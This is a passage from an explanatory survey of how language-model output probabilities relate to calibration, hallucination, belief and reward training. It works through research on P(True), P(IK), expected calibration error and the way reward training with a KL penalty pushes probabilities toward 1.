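
where ∝ means "is proportional to". The more likely a certain kind of writer is to produce the text so far, the more weight that writer gets in predicting the rest.

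Suppose 90% of quiz answers come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and 10% from unreliable ones, who are right 20% of the time. With no earlier answers in the prompt, the next answer is correct with probability 0.875. If the prompt contains one wrong answer, this falls to 0.47. After three wrong answers it is 0.20, because the writer is almost certainly unreliable. A perfect predictor should make this change, since a page with three wrong answers is likely to contain a fourth.

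The misleading prompt does not remove what the model has learned, because it does not change the model's parameters. Without the wrong answers, the probability is 0.875 again. Burns and colleagues used misleading prompts to test contrast-consistent search, a method for training truth probes without labels.

The coin experiments measured the same effect. When Gupta and colleagues put a series of tosses in the prompt, as few as three brought the predictions noticeably closer to the coin's actual bias, and the examples had more influence than an explicit statement of the bias. Recent tosses counted for more than earlier ones. In the formula that best fitted the base model Llama 3.1 8B, a toss lost about 12% of its weight with each new toss, and in the instruction-tuned version it lost more than half.

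The prompts in TruthfulQA also changed who seemed to be speaking. For the largest GPT-3 model, the choice of prompt had a large effect on the share of truthful answers but not on the share that were both true and informative. The prompt that encouraged truthful answers therefore worked mainly by making the implied speaker more cautious, which produced more answers like "No comment".

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that no neutral prompt can bring out a model's own view, because the model can base its answer on anything in the prompt and on anything missing from it. An instruction to tell the truth is one more piece of text that can affect the answer. Post-training makes one kind of speaker, the helpful assistant, much more likely from the start. That is a good reason to expect fewer superstitions from a chatbot than from a base model,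 but the chatbot's answers still reflect what that speaker would probably say, which is not necessarily what the model believes.

### Tracking the truth in order to predict text

Knowing what is true can still help a model predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann compare a language model to an investor who cares only about profit but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, a model that distinguishes true statements from false ones may be better at predicting text such as atlases, laboratory reports and football results.

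Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they repeated the colour test on larger models. With five examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model named the right colour for 82% of the one-colour objects and Google's PaLM for 81%, compared with 44% for the word counts from Google Books. These two models' predictions also agreed more closely with the human ratings than with the word counts, while the reverse was true for smaller versions.

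This shows that the large models did more than repeat the colour word that most often appears next to an object's name. They may still have relied only on what people write. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the typical colour may be stated in longer passages that their counts missed, and the models may have learned what usually follows a word like "most". Without the examples in the prompt, PaLM got only 53%, perhaps because nothing else made it clear enough that the text was a list of typical colours.

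Even a model with perfectly accurate beliefs can give a false answer a high probability. To predict a schoolchild's answers on a geography test, it helps to know both that Canberra is the capital of Australia and that children often write "Sydney". The better the model is at predicting such answers, the more probability it will give to "Sydney" when the test already contains a series of typical mistakes.

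On some subjects, the truth may also be of little use for prediction. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that accurate beliefs are not an advantage in every situation, and they treat whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. If nearly every text on a subject repeats the same myth, a model gains almost nothing by learning that the myth is false. It will then give the same answer as a model that has learned the truth but is predicting a writer who hasn't, so we can't use the probability of that answer to tell the two models apart.

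## Calibration and what it shows

Although a language model learns from what people write, its probabilities may match how often its answers are correct. Researchers test this on questions with known answers. A model is calibrated on a set of questions if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with probability p are correct. For example, of fifty answers with a probability of 0.8 each, about forty should be correct.

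The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by their probability, which the literature calls the model's confidence. In each bin, the researcher takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

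Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80 right, and gives another 100 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap is 0.1 for the answers at 0.9 and zero for those at 0.6, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The model in this example is right on 140 of its 200 answers, or 70%. Replacing every confidence with 0.7 would reduce the ECE to zero, but the confidences would no longer give any reason to check one answer before another. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out this weakness and describe two measures that don't share it.

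The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower Brier scores are better. For the 200 answers, the three measures come out as follows:

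| Confidences | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (original) | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.45 and 0.3 (original, halved) | 0.325 | 0.62 | 0.306 |

Halving the confidences makes them far too low but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the answers stay in the same order. The Brier score gets worse, because it depends on calibration as well as on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

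### Calibration on lettered options

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found all three badly calibrated. When asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 gave "respiration" a probability of 1.00 and "photosynthesis", the right answer, 0.00, both rounded to two decimal places. Part of the problem was that the probabilities depended on wording. For a question about someone who had practised for months for a driving test, the correct answer got 0.04 when worded as "devoted" and 0.94 when worded as "dedicated".

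Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic got much better results in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using larger models and a different format. They tested mainly base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues had listed the options in the prompt but scored the text of each answer. Kadavath and colleagues scored only the option's letter, such as "(B)", so probability was no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. In this format the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests. Calibration generally improved with size, and improved again when the prompt included five worked examples.

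The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and larger models did not do worse on it than smaller ones. These results may differ from those of the original test because the models were shown answer options instead of having to write their own answers. A model that would write a common misconception may still give more probability to the correct answer when shown both.

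Calibration became much worse, and accuracy fell sharply, when the researchers replaced the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Even the largest model gave this option too little probability, and twenty worked examples didn't help. A model can choose between concrete options just by scoring one above the others, but "none of the above" is right only if every other option is wrong, however plausible the best of them looks.

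### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues therefore also gave the model a question with one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability the model assigned to "True" P(True). When the proposed answers came from existing tests, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

The models then judged answers they had written themselves, which was harder. Without worked examples, P(True), the probability a model gave to an answer being true, was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty worked examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on tasks with short answers. When the largest model gave an answer a P(True) above 50%, that answer was right much more often than its answers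 in general.

P(True) also depends on who seems to have proposed the answer. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, even though the answer is equally likely to be true in both cases.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is a model's prediction, before it writes an answer, of how often its sampled answers to a question will be right. The researchers added an extra output to the model and trained it, along with the rest of the network, to make this prediction. They drew 30 answers per question, so if 20 were right, the training target was two thirds. A high success rate need not mean knowledge of a fact. If someone asks for any composite number between 1 and 100, a model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right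 about three quarters of the time.

After training on trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions, but it transferred poorly to other tasks. The table gives the AUROC and Brier score for the largest model, first with training on trivia alone and then with training on the first four tasks listed:

| Test | Trained on trivia (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
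|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a story passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

On story passages, the trivia-trained model gave low probabilities throughout. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time. On arithmetic, it ranked questions well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic.

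P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for any language model. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size on different text, then compared them on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model, but the difference is small, at about six percentage points.

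### A temperature fix for post-trained models

The results above are for base models. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies people prefer. These models looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 removed most of the problem on all three tests they tried. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 0.97 into 0.80. The order of the options doesn't change, so the model's top choice stays the same.

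The original probabilities must therefore have contained much of the information needed for calibration, but on a distorted scale. Kadavath and colleagues warn that heavier reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no single temperature can correct.

### Pooling answers by meaning

Letters avoid the problem of different wordings, but most questions people ask a chatbot have no list of options. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured calibration on such open questions. For each question, they sampled 50 replies at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, to estimate the probability of each answer. A simple program compared the final results of most mathematics replies, and a second language model grouped the others. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50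 replies as the confidence. If 35 replies mean Paris, the model's answer is "Paris" with a confidence of 0.7.

Training a base model to predict tokens doesn't directly reward calibration over meanings, but Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it can emerge. Suppose that on questions where a model's confidence is 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every string in the largest group by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3, would then improve its predictions. The probabilities would still sum to 1, because 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.6 + 0.4.

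The training loss is the negative logprob of the correct text, so on average the correction changes it by

−0.6 × ln(6/7) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ −0.023

The loss falls, so a simple correction can improve a model with this miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if reweighting the largest group according to its confidence cannot lower the loss.

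The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that training on prediction loss finds every improvement the model can easily learn, and that this correction is one of them. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make all Paris answers a little less likely, it has to adjust its probabilities from the first token on. The correction is therefore easy to learn only if the network can estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up with a Paris answer. It doesn't need to know whether Paris is correct. Only weaker claims have been proved for these two steps, so the researchers tested what the argument predicts.

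### Three predictions and their tests

If the argument is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Post-training with rewards may break calibration because its objective is no longer to minimise prediction loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, may also break it because the model often cannot predict its final answer before reasoning.

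Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of trivia and factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems, always with five examples in the prompt. They measured the error with a smoothed version of the ECE. These are the errors for Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition-level mathematics:

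| Style of reply | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| One sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.203 | 0.126 |

The versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Across all four datasets, nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were as well calibrated as large ones, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

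An error of 0.947 means the post-trained model put almost all its probability on one answer and was wrong about 95% of the time. The format may have contributed to this extreme result, since Qwen models sometimes started reasoning even when told to give only the answer, and the researchers discarded replies that were too long. But post-trained models from other families were often overconfident too.

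A comparison of three related models gives better evidence about the cause of miscalibration. The first was the base model Mistral-7B. The second was trained to imitate example replies, which still minimises prediction loss, and the third was trained further on people's preferences between replies. The third model was significantly miscalibrated while the other two did better, so instruction tuning in itself is not the cause.

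On school mathematics, base models that used chain of thought were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 replies to a question reach the right answer and the other 20 make various mistakes. The confidence in the most common answer is 0.6, but that answer is right, and if this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100%. Chain of thought made calibration worse here, even though the most common answer was almost always correct.

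Nakkiran and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. They tested each model with three reply styles, for 15 cases in total. The original model was well calibrated in the cases where the add-on learned the distribution easily. The cases with large errors were those with chain of thought and the one where the smallest model answered in sentences.

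The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, for example. Matching the training text gives good calibration on trivia and mathematics because the usual answers to those questions are mostly correct, but the usual answers to questions about common misconceptions are not.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

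Calibration can require a language model to make false statements. Kalai and Vempala proved this in a simplified setting in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), where "hallucinate" means to state something plausible but false. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, and assume that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact.

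Suppose that 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears in no other document. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of new documents will then state facts that were not in the training data at all. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would give them a total probability of 1, although they make up only 80% of new text. A calibrated model has to give the remaining 20% to statements it has never seen. Since the facts follow no pattern, it can't tell which of these are true, and false ones are vastly more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. In simplified form, the theorem is

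hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

How small the last terms are depends on the assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the bound becomes uninformative when the training set is large compared with the number of possible unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability.

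The theorem covers less than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or errors about facts that occur many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles are mentioned in many places, so the theorem also doesn't explain why language models invent references, one of their best-known failures.

Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated when its probabilities match how often statements occur in text, while the ECE compares them with how often answers are right. An assistant that answers the questions it can and otherwise says "I don't know" never states a falsehood, and its confidences could match its accuracy perfectly. It is miscalibrated only as a predictor of text, because people who write about lunches and birthdays rarely say that they don't know the facts.

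### Guessing and grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a question and can decline to answer. They also made it more general by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose a program has to sort statements into valid ones and errors, and half of its test cases are of each kind. Any language model can serve as the sorter if one treats a statement as valid whenever its probability exceeds a certain threshold. The model's rate of errors in writing is then at least

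2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid statements / number of possible errors) − δ

where δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. If nothing in the data distinguishes valid statements from errors, the sorter is wrong half the time and the bound is close to 1. The paper argues that δ should be small after pretraining, for much the same reason as Nakkiran and colleagues give. If it were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss.

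A base model that has learned how people write dates, but has no information about a person's birthday, should give each date a probability of about 1/365. Whatever date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. Producing that date does not show that the model believes it, because the model gives it a probability of less than 0.003. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

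"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still give confident false answers after post-training because of how tests are graded. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3, so it is better to decline and score 0.

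This explanation is plausible, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues' paper contains no experiment that tests it. Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but they do not show how much each contributes. They also acknowledge that they treat all errors as equally bad, so that a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

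Researchers also disagree about whether hallucination can be avoided at all. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts the statistical account with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, because Xu and colleagues count any mismatch with the correct output as a hallucination, which can include "I don't know."

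Training can teach models to decline to answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model with only 4 billion parameters reached calibration comparable to that of leading models. It also found that, among several leading models, the more accurate ones were not better calibrated. Reinforcement learning can improve or damage calibration, depending on what it rewards.

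### From calibration to belief

Calibration alone doesn't show that a model's probability is its degree of belief, even if the model is right 90% of the time when its probability is 0.9. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true and false statements, and a forecaster gives each one a 50% chance of being true. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because half the statements are true, but knows nothing about any of them. Kalai and Vempala mention a similar case, a weather forecaster who announces the annual average chance of rain every day.

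Calibrated probabilities that vary from case to case don't require beliefs. An insurer's mortality table can give well-calibrated probabilities of death for people of every age, and nobody thinks the table believes anything. People do have beliefs but are often overconfident, so calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for belief.

Calibration is also a property of a whole set of answers, so it doesn't show how strongly a model believes a particular proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions and 100 history questions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 60 of the geography questions and all of the history questions right. It is perfectly calibrated over the 200 questions, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 on each subject separately.

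Researchers can also calibrate a model's probabilities without changing the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues did this by raising the temperature to 2.5, which changed only the last step of the calculation, where scores are converted to probabilities. If calibration turned probabilities into credences, a researcher could give a model credences by adjusting one number.

A calibration test compares a model's confidence with how often its answers match an answer key, and the key can be wrong. If the people who wrote the key share a misconception with the people who wrote the training text, a model can repeat the misconception and still be calibrated on the test. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not separate the truth from "what humans say".

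Calibration is better evidence when the confidences also differ from one question to another. For a perfectly calibrated model,

Brier score = r × (1 − r) − Var(p)

where r is the share of right answers and Var(p) is the variance of the confidences. For the forecaster who always says 50%, the variance is zero and the score is 0.25. Another forecaster might say 90% for half of the statements and 10% for the other half, and be calibrated. The variance is then 0.16 and the score 0.09. To get this score, the forecaster must have some information about which statements are true.

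When a base model's confidence ranges from low to high and matches its accuracy throughout, something in its computation must vary with whether its answers are right. Its probabilities can't reflect only style or how common a phrase is. This is a substantial finding because training didn't directly target this.

Some of the results are also what we would expect from a credence. When Kadavath and colleagues asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. With a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt, it rose to 78%, although the training for P(IK) had included no such articles. A credence should respond to relevant evidence in this way, but so should a good estimate of whether the next piece of text will match the answer key, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

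The more immediate problem for users of commercial models is that developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include them, and showed that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test and the post-trained model less so.

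## Choosing an answer and estimating a probability

Wagner and Abend argue that the loss of calibration after post-training, which researchers usually describe as damage, is what we should expect from a model that has learned to answer well. A weather forecaster who thinks rain has a 60% chance on each of the next hundred days, and who earns a point for each correct one-word forecast, should say "rain" every day. Her forecasts would be "rain" 100% of the time, even though she isn't certain of rain on any of those days.

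Applied to language models, the argument has five steps:

1. A system that earns a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one does best by always giving its best guess.
2. Post-training, together with a prompt that asks a question, turns a language model into such a system.
3. The probability a model gives to an answer is the rate at which it would produce that answer.
4. An ideal model of this kind therefore gives its best guess a probability near 1, even if the guess has only a 60% chance of being right.
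5. The gap between 1 and 0.6 is not a calibration failure, because the two numbers measure different things.

A model gets the most answers right, on average, by always giving its best guess. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and the other 40%, and the model gives the first with probability q and the second otherwise. Its expected share of right answers is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 1, where the model is right 60% of the time. With q = 0.6, its output probability would match the first answer's chance of being right, but it would be right only 52% of the time.

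Wagner and Abend apply this to the question "When was Mark Bils born?", which comes from a study by Yona and colleagues. One model gives a date, and another gives the same date but adds that it is not sure. Yona and colleagues treated the output probability as the model's real confidence, so if the second model gave that date almost every time, they would count its hedge as unnecessary. Wagner and Abend reply that both models should give the same date every time if neither has a better guess. The hedge can still be appropriate, because it expresses doubt about whether the date is right.

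### One coin, three probabilities

Wagner and Abend's main example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose that it lands heads 60% of the time. There are then three different distributions that a model could be aiming for, and each has its own ideal probability for "heads" (the 0.75 is invented):

| Target | What it describes | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Completion distribution | What texts about the toss go on to say | 0.75 |
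| Response distribution | What someone trying to guess right would answer | 1 |
| Event distribution | How the coin lands | 0.60 |

The completion probability would also be 0.60 if every writer had seen the toss and reported it faithfully, without favouring heads.

If the writer did not see the toss and has to guess, the completion probability would normally be 0.60 only if the writer estimates the coin's bias correctly and guesses at random in proportion to that estimate, which is a poor way to guess right. Suppose 70% of writers always guess heads and the other 30% guess heads with probability 0.6. A perfect predictor of their text would give "heads" a probability of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. So even a base model can give "heads" a probability well above 0.60 simply because it predicts people who are guessing. Wagner and Abend note that real people add some randomness to their guesses.

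### Asking a question is not enough

The weakest part of the argument is the role it gives to the question in the prompt. Suppose a base model is predicting the answer sheet of a quiz, written by someone who knows the answers. The model has learned only enough to give one answer a 60% chance and the other 40%. If it gives the first answer a probability of q, its expected training loss is

−0.6 × ln(q) − 0.4 × ln(1 − q)

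The expected log loss is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67. At q = 0.99 it is 1.85, because the loss is large whenever the second answer is correct. If the model instead got a point for each right answer to the same question, q = 1 would give the highest expected score.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, uses the same loss as base training, so we should expect it to harm calibration less than training with rewards does. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of three related Mistral models fits this expectation. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. For the mathematics and trivia tasks, the fine-tuning examples were the model's own reasoning on questions it had answered correctly.

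Wagner and Abend say that Kadavath and colleagues, among others, should not have been surprised by poor calibration. But the base models in Kadavath and colleagues' study also answered questions, and the largest were well calibrated. Wagner and Abend's argument works for training that rewards right answers but is much less convincing for question answering in general.

### How rewards raise a probability

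Developers rarely let a model pursue rewards without limit. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which keeps the probability of the best guess below 1. In its usual form, training tries to maximise

Σ p(a) × r(a) − β × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / p0(a))

Here p0(a) is the probability of answer a before reward training, p(a) is its probability afterwards, r(a) is its expected reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one and is zero if they are the same.

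At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot increase the total. The gain from a little more probability must therefore be the same for every answer:

r(a) − β × ln(p(a) / p0(a)) − β = constant

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p0(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the two answers start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that, across many questions the model cannot usefully tell apart, the first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, so their expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, the first answer gets a weight of 0.6 × exp(6), about 242, and the second gets 0.4 × exp(4), about 22. The first answer's new probability is 242/264, about 0.92.

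The model now answers correctly 58% of the time, up from 52% and close to the maximum of 60%. But the first answer is still right only 60% of the time, so training has changed how the model chooses without teaching it anything about the questions. The output probability would be 0.99 with a weaker penalty (β = 0.05) and 0.65 with a stronger one (β = 1). Developers choose β, so they would partly determine how sure the model looks.

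Real training only approximates this result, and the reward is often a prediction of what human raters prefer. If raters like answers that agree with them, the same formula makes the model more likely to agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense mention this tendency, called sycophancy, as one way training on human feedback distorts confidence.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

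OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of the change. OpenAI took part of MMLU, grouped the options A to D by the probability the model gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's points lay close to the line of perfect calibration, but the post-trained model was much less well calibrated on the same questions.

The base and post-trained models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams that OpenAI tried, and post-training greatly improved performance on TruthfulQA. So post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable as estimates of correctness without making its answers worse. This fits Wagner and Abend's account, though a plot of two versions of one model from 2023 can't show which part of the training was responsible.

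In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still describe such results as a defect. They think developers measure accuracy but not calibration, and optimise what they measure. Wagner and Abend reply that the output probability and the chance of being right were "never supposed to coincide".

The two sides mostly disagree about what the output probability is for. If a developer shows a user an output probability of 0.92 as the model's confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, the number is misleading whatever the model was trained to do. Under Wagner and Abend's argument, the person who labelled the number "confidence" is to blame, not the training. They would rather have the model write out a probability as part of its answer.

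### Coins, cards and opening words

Output probabilities can also be close to 1 when there is no best guess. For *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten tasks involving chance, such as flipping a coin or picking a card. They ran each task five times as it stood and five times with an added instruction such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". These are some of the average probabilities with the added instruction:

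| Task | True probability of each outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Roll a fair die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both models always answered "heads" for the coin and 4 for the die. With the added instruction, DeepSeek always picked the seven of hearts. Every reply was a possible outcome, and in separate conversations both models could state the correct odds. The 0.999 probability for "heads" is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4.1 expects fair coins to land heads.

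Wagner and Abend's argument explains only part of this. A system that earns a point for a right guess gains nothing by favoring heads on a fair coin, since any mixture of guesses is right half the time. In the formula, equal rewards leave the original probabilities unchanged. If a base model gave "heads" a probability of 0.7, reward training with β = 0.1 would raise it to 0.999 only if heads earned about 0.6 more reward than tails on average. Something else must have contributed, perhaps a preference in the reward or a side effect of the training method. A user who asks for a fair coin flip wants a random outcome, so here the output probability should be 0.5.

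A prompt can also leave it unclear whether the model should reproduce the odds or choose the likeliest answer. Toney-Wails and Wails describe earlier tests by Lovering and colleagues, in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of 17 red and 99 blue marbles and the model has to supply the colour. A model that reproduces the odds should give "blue" a probability of 0.85, while one that chooses the likelier colour should give it nearly 1. Lovering and colleagues took 0.85 as the standard and found that models from four families did not match it and that the results depended on the prompt.

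Kim and No's *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* reports a clearer case of a high probability that has little to do with being right. The most probable opening token in Gemma4-31B's solutions had a probability of 0.995. Such solutions usually open with a word like "First", "Let" or "To". Starting with the twentieth most probable token, which had a probability of about 0.0000003, lowered the share of problems solved only from 96.66% to 96.63%.

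Across nine combinations of model and test, the most probable opening was between about a thousand and ten million times as probable as the twentieth, but the share of solutions that were correct never differed by more than 6.3 percentage points. Kim and No also found that the most probable opening became more probable during reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the method giving every token in a solution the same credit, so that a common opening gets credit for the reasoning that follows it. But a common opening is also penalised for more of the failures, so this can't be the whole explanation.

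### The probability of an answer after reasoning

For a reasoning model, the probability of an answer given only the question is an average over all the chains of reasoning the model might have written:

P(a | question) = Σ P(c | question) × P(a | question, c)

where the sum runs over every possible chain c. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains conclude that the answer to a word problem is 12, while the other 40% misread a sentence and conclude that it is 15. After either conclusion, the model gives the number it has just reached a probability of 0.99. One user might therefore see 0.99 next to "12" and another might see 0.99 next to "15". The two numbers don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different reasoning. But neither is the model's probability for an answer given the question, which is about 0.6 for 12 and 0.4 for 15.

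People's confidence also depends on their own reasoning, and someone who has just worked out that the answer is 12 should be more confident in it than before. But a careful person who doubts one of the steps also doubts the result, whereas the model may give the answer a probability of 0.99 only because it is repeating the line above.

Sampling several chains of reasoning and counting the answers estimates the probability that the model gives each answer to the question, which measures how consistently it reaches that answer. If an answer's true share is 0.6, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15 with ten chains and about 0.05 with a hundred. More chains make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct a mistake that most chains make.

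Reward training affects this share too. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training multiplies the probability of every chain that ends in the same answer by the same factor. The formula then applies to answers just as it did without reasoning, and a share of 0.6 can become 0.92. Sampling many chains therefore avoids relying on a single one, but it still measures how often a trained system chooses an answer.

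### Completing a sentence and saying what comes next

Researchers who study a model's knowledge of language can read its probabilities directly or ask it a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two methods. For example, a researcher could give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

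Hu and Levy assumed that a model that did the second task perfectly "should have identical probability distributions" in both cases. Wagner and Abend reject this. If "are" follows these words in 30% of texts and is the most common continuation, a perfect predictor of text gives it a probability of 0.3. But when asked for the most likely word, a perfect model would answer "are" every time, so it would give "are" a probability of 1. Wagner and Abend conclude that the differences Hu and Levy found are not a deficiency in the models.

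Wagner and Abend are right about the assumption, but how far this explains the results depends on the experiment. Hu and Levy tested six models, three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the word-prediction experiment, they scored each method by the log probability it gave to the word that actually ended the sentence. A perfect answerer would give every word except the most common one a probability near 0, so it would score badly whenever the sentence ended with a different word. Wagner and Abend's distinction therefore predicts a gap between the methods in this experiment.

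Another experiment asked which of two words is the more likely ending, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview". Hu and Levy counted only how often the sensible word got the higher probability. A perfect answerer would give "arrow" 1 and "interview" 0, so it would score as well as a perfect predictor. The same is true of an experiment that showed the models a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better. But reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results in these experiments too, which the difference between choosing and estimating can't explain. The exceptions included the two GPT-3.5 models on the choice between words.

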